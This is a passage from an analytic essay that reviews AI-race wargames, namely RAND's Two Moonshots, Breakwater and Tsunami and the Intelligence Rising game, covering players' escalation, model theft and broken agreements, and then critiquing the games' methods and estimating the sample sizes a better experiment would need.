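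*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn from American intelligence that China's leadership has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players recommend a response to the president.

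Players who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider helping American AI in ways that could destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

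The players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Two people could read the same intelligence report and disagree about the deadline because one took AGI to mean the equivalent of a capable office worker and the other a superintelligence. The players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would be real and lasting.

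Bypassing procedures would let a government choose a response faster, which matters if takeoff takes only weeks. But during those procedures somebody might ask for a second source, which would be useful because a single alarm in the earlier example was false about five times out of six.

Predd and colleagues didn't randomly assign players' beliefs about first-mover advantage, so they can't show that believing in one makes people more aggressive. Players who distrusted China from the start might have been more likely both to believe in the advantage and to favour a tough response. RAND could test this by telling half of the groups that experts expect the advantage to last and the other half that experts expect it to fade. The exercise also had no Chinese team, so it can't show how China would respond to the players' advice.

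A newer RAND game, Breakwater, deals more directly with contested formation. RAND uses it to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other's progress, and how their beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect the risks they take (RAND, *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026). RAND describes its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so the game isn't yet evidence for a particular rate of attack. Another game, Tsunami, covers a later stage, in which leaders have to fit AGI into their economies and armed forces while they deal with other states (RAND, *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, 2025).

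### Intelligence Rising

The longest record comes from a game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, usually representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies.

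Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either decision secret. The facilitator then resolves all the actions at once, often with dice, using each team's budget and its scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power. Research advances through four levels, the last of which is "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

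In quite a few games, the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the last level. For example, China and the Chinese company Tencent might launch a cyberattack on Google's parent company, Alphabet, to halt its research or steal the result. The facilitators say they have become much more worried about a war over AI since they began running the game. They think the side in second place feels justified in attacking because it has no guarantee that its state will survive if the leader succeeds.

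How often this happens is unclear. Races end this way "often" according to the paper's summary, in "quite a few games" according to its detailed results, and "sometimes" according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), but none of these gives a count. Facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory.

Several teams often reached the last level together, but this is weak evidence that no single project will win. Each turn lasts two years and all actions in it take effect together, so two projects that finish eighteen months apart can count as tied. The game can't represent a seven-month lead or a three-week takeoff.

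Its results on secrecy are more informative. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Late in a game, one alliance was often ahead in AI while the other was ahead in hacking, so a successful theft could suddenly change which alliance led in AI. Teams could build up cyber power in secret, whereas everyone could see an army grow. The facilitators found that the hidden build-up could be more destabilising, as Debs and Monteiro's theory would suggest.

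Occasionally, a game ended because one team gained a decisive advantage through cyber power before anyone had built transformative AI. This was the closest the game came to quiet consolidation. Violent conflict was more common. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to take control of its chip factories, and the invasion slowed Western AI without stopping it. Teams used nuclear weapons in a few games.

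Agreements helped when players started building trust early and agreed to strict checks. Few games had an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and usually at least one party secretly broke it. Last-minute talks mostly failed. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires a promise that democratic and non-democratic states will both keep their independence, whoever wins. Patell and Guest found that it is very hard for a leader to make this promise believable.

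No team in these games delayed the release of transformative AI over immediate safety concerns, though the facilitators explicitly offered almost all of them the choice. OpenAI held back a version of Astra in 2026, but releasing it wouldn't have won the race outright. Also, a player who releases an unsafe system in the last ten minutes of a game doesn't face an investigation or lose customers.

### What can role-play reveal?

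Exercises are best at showing how two sides can understand the same action differently. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a private crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A planner working alone might never have thought of that reading. An AI company that moved its computers to a safer place, or a government that stopped publishing research, could be misread in the same way.

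A single game with such a result shows that a misunderstanding is possible, but not how likely it is. According to an article in War on the Rocks, most wargames described as analytic don't adequately measure statistical significance, correct for bias or include enough comparison games. Players' backgrounds also affect what they do, in ways that are hard to measure or control.

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game whose three facilitators helped design it, decided what happened in play and then reported the results. Nearly half of the games took place in Britain, and the five largest sessions were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk. The facilitators' report that China acted more consistently on safety than the United States therefore describes what these players thought China would do. It is useful for studying Western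 expectations of China but is poor evidence of how China would act.

A better experiment could vary takeoff speed and the size of the lead independently and count the games in which followers attack. If they attacked in 30 percent of games with one setting of a factor and 60 percent with the other, researchers would need about 42 games with each setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The same 84 games could test both factors, with 21 games for each combination of speed and lead. That is roughly twice the number of Intelligence Rising games, but RAND's 52 sessions in a year suggest it is feasible.

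It would take about four times as many games, around 336, to detect an equally large effect that appeared only when speed and lead were combined. Bostrom's comparison implies such an effect, because a lead matters most when it is longer than the takeoff.
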